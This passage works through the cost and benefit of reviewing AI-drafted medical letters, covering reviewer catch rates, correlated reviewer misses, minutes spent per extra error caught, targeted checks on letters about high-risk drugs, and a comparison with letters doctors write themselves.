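If 10% of a model's letters contain errors, raising the reviewer's catch rate from 50% to 90% cuts the share of flawed letters that get through from 5% to 1%. A model with a 1% error rate would achieve the same result even if the reviewer caught nothing. A better model can therefore do as much for patients as a much stricter review, provided that reviewers don't relax because the model is better.

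A second reviewer helps less than one might expect because reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If two reviewers each caught 75% of errors independently, together they would miss only about 6%. But if half of the errors are easy and always caught, and each reviewer independently catches only half of the hard ones, each still catches 75% overall, but together they miss 12.5%, twice as many. A second reviewer who checks something different, such as a pharmacist comparing the letter with the dispensing record, is likely to catch more of what the doctor missed.

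To weigh the time, let $t$ be the extra minutes per letter, $h$ the share of drafts with a serious error, and $\Delta c$ the increase in the catch rate. Then

$$\text{minutes per extra error caught} = \frac{t}{h\,\Delta c}.$$

Suppose the procedure adds two minutes per letter and raises the share of flawed drafts caught from 60% to 85%. If 5% of drafts are flawed, doctors spend 160 minutes for each extra error they catch. If 1% are flawed, they spend 800 minutes, or more than 13 hours. Either amount of time may be worth spending to prevent a major bleed, but not to correct a clinic's telephone number.

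Limiting the extra check to letters where errors could do the most harm reduces the time spent per error caught. If 30% of the letters mention a high-risk drug and these letters contain 80% of the serious errors, doing the extra check only on them takes 600 minutes per 1,000 letters instead of 2,000. At a 5% error rate, it would catch 10 additional errors instead of 12.5, at one hour per error.

Forming an opinion first also takes time. In the workflow trial, physicians who answered before seeing the AI took about 11.5 minutes per case, compared with 10.5 for those who saw it first. The difference was not statistically significant, but it grew to about 1.5 minutes when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. These were full diagnostic exercises, so listing the key facts for a letter should take less time.

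The hospital should compare reviewed AI drafts with letters that doctors write themselves. Suppose a doctor takes eight minutes to write a letter and makes a serious error in 1.5% of them, while ordinary review of an AI draft takes three minutes. If 5% of the drafts contain a serious error and ordinary review catches 60% of those, 2% of the signed letters will still contain one, so the doctor saves five minutes but more patients are exposed to serious errors. If two more minutes of checking raise the catch rate to 85%, only 0.75% of the signed letters will contain one, and the doctor still saves three minutes.
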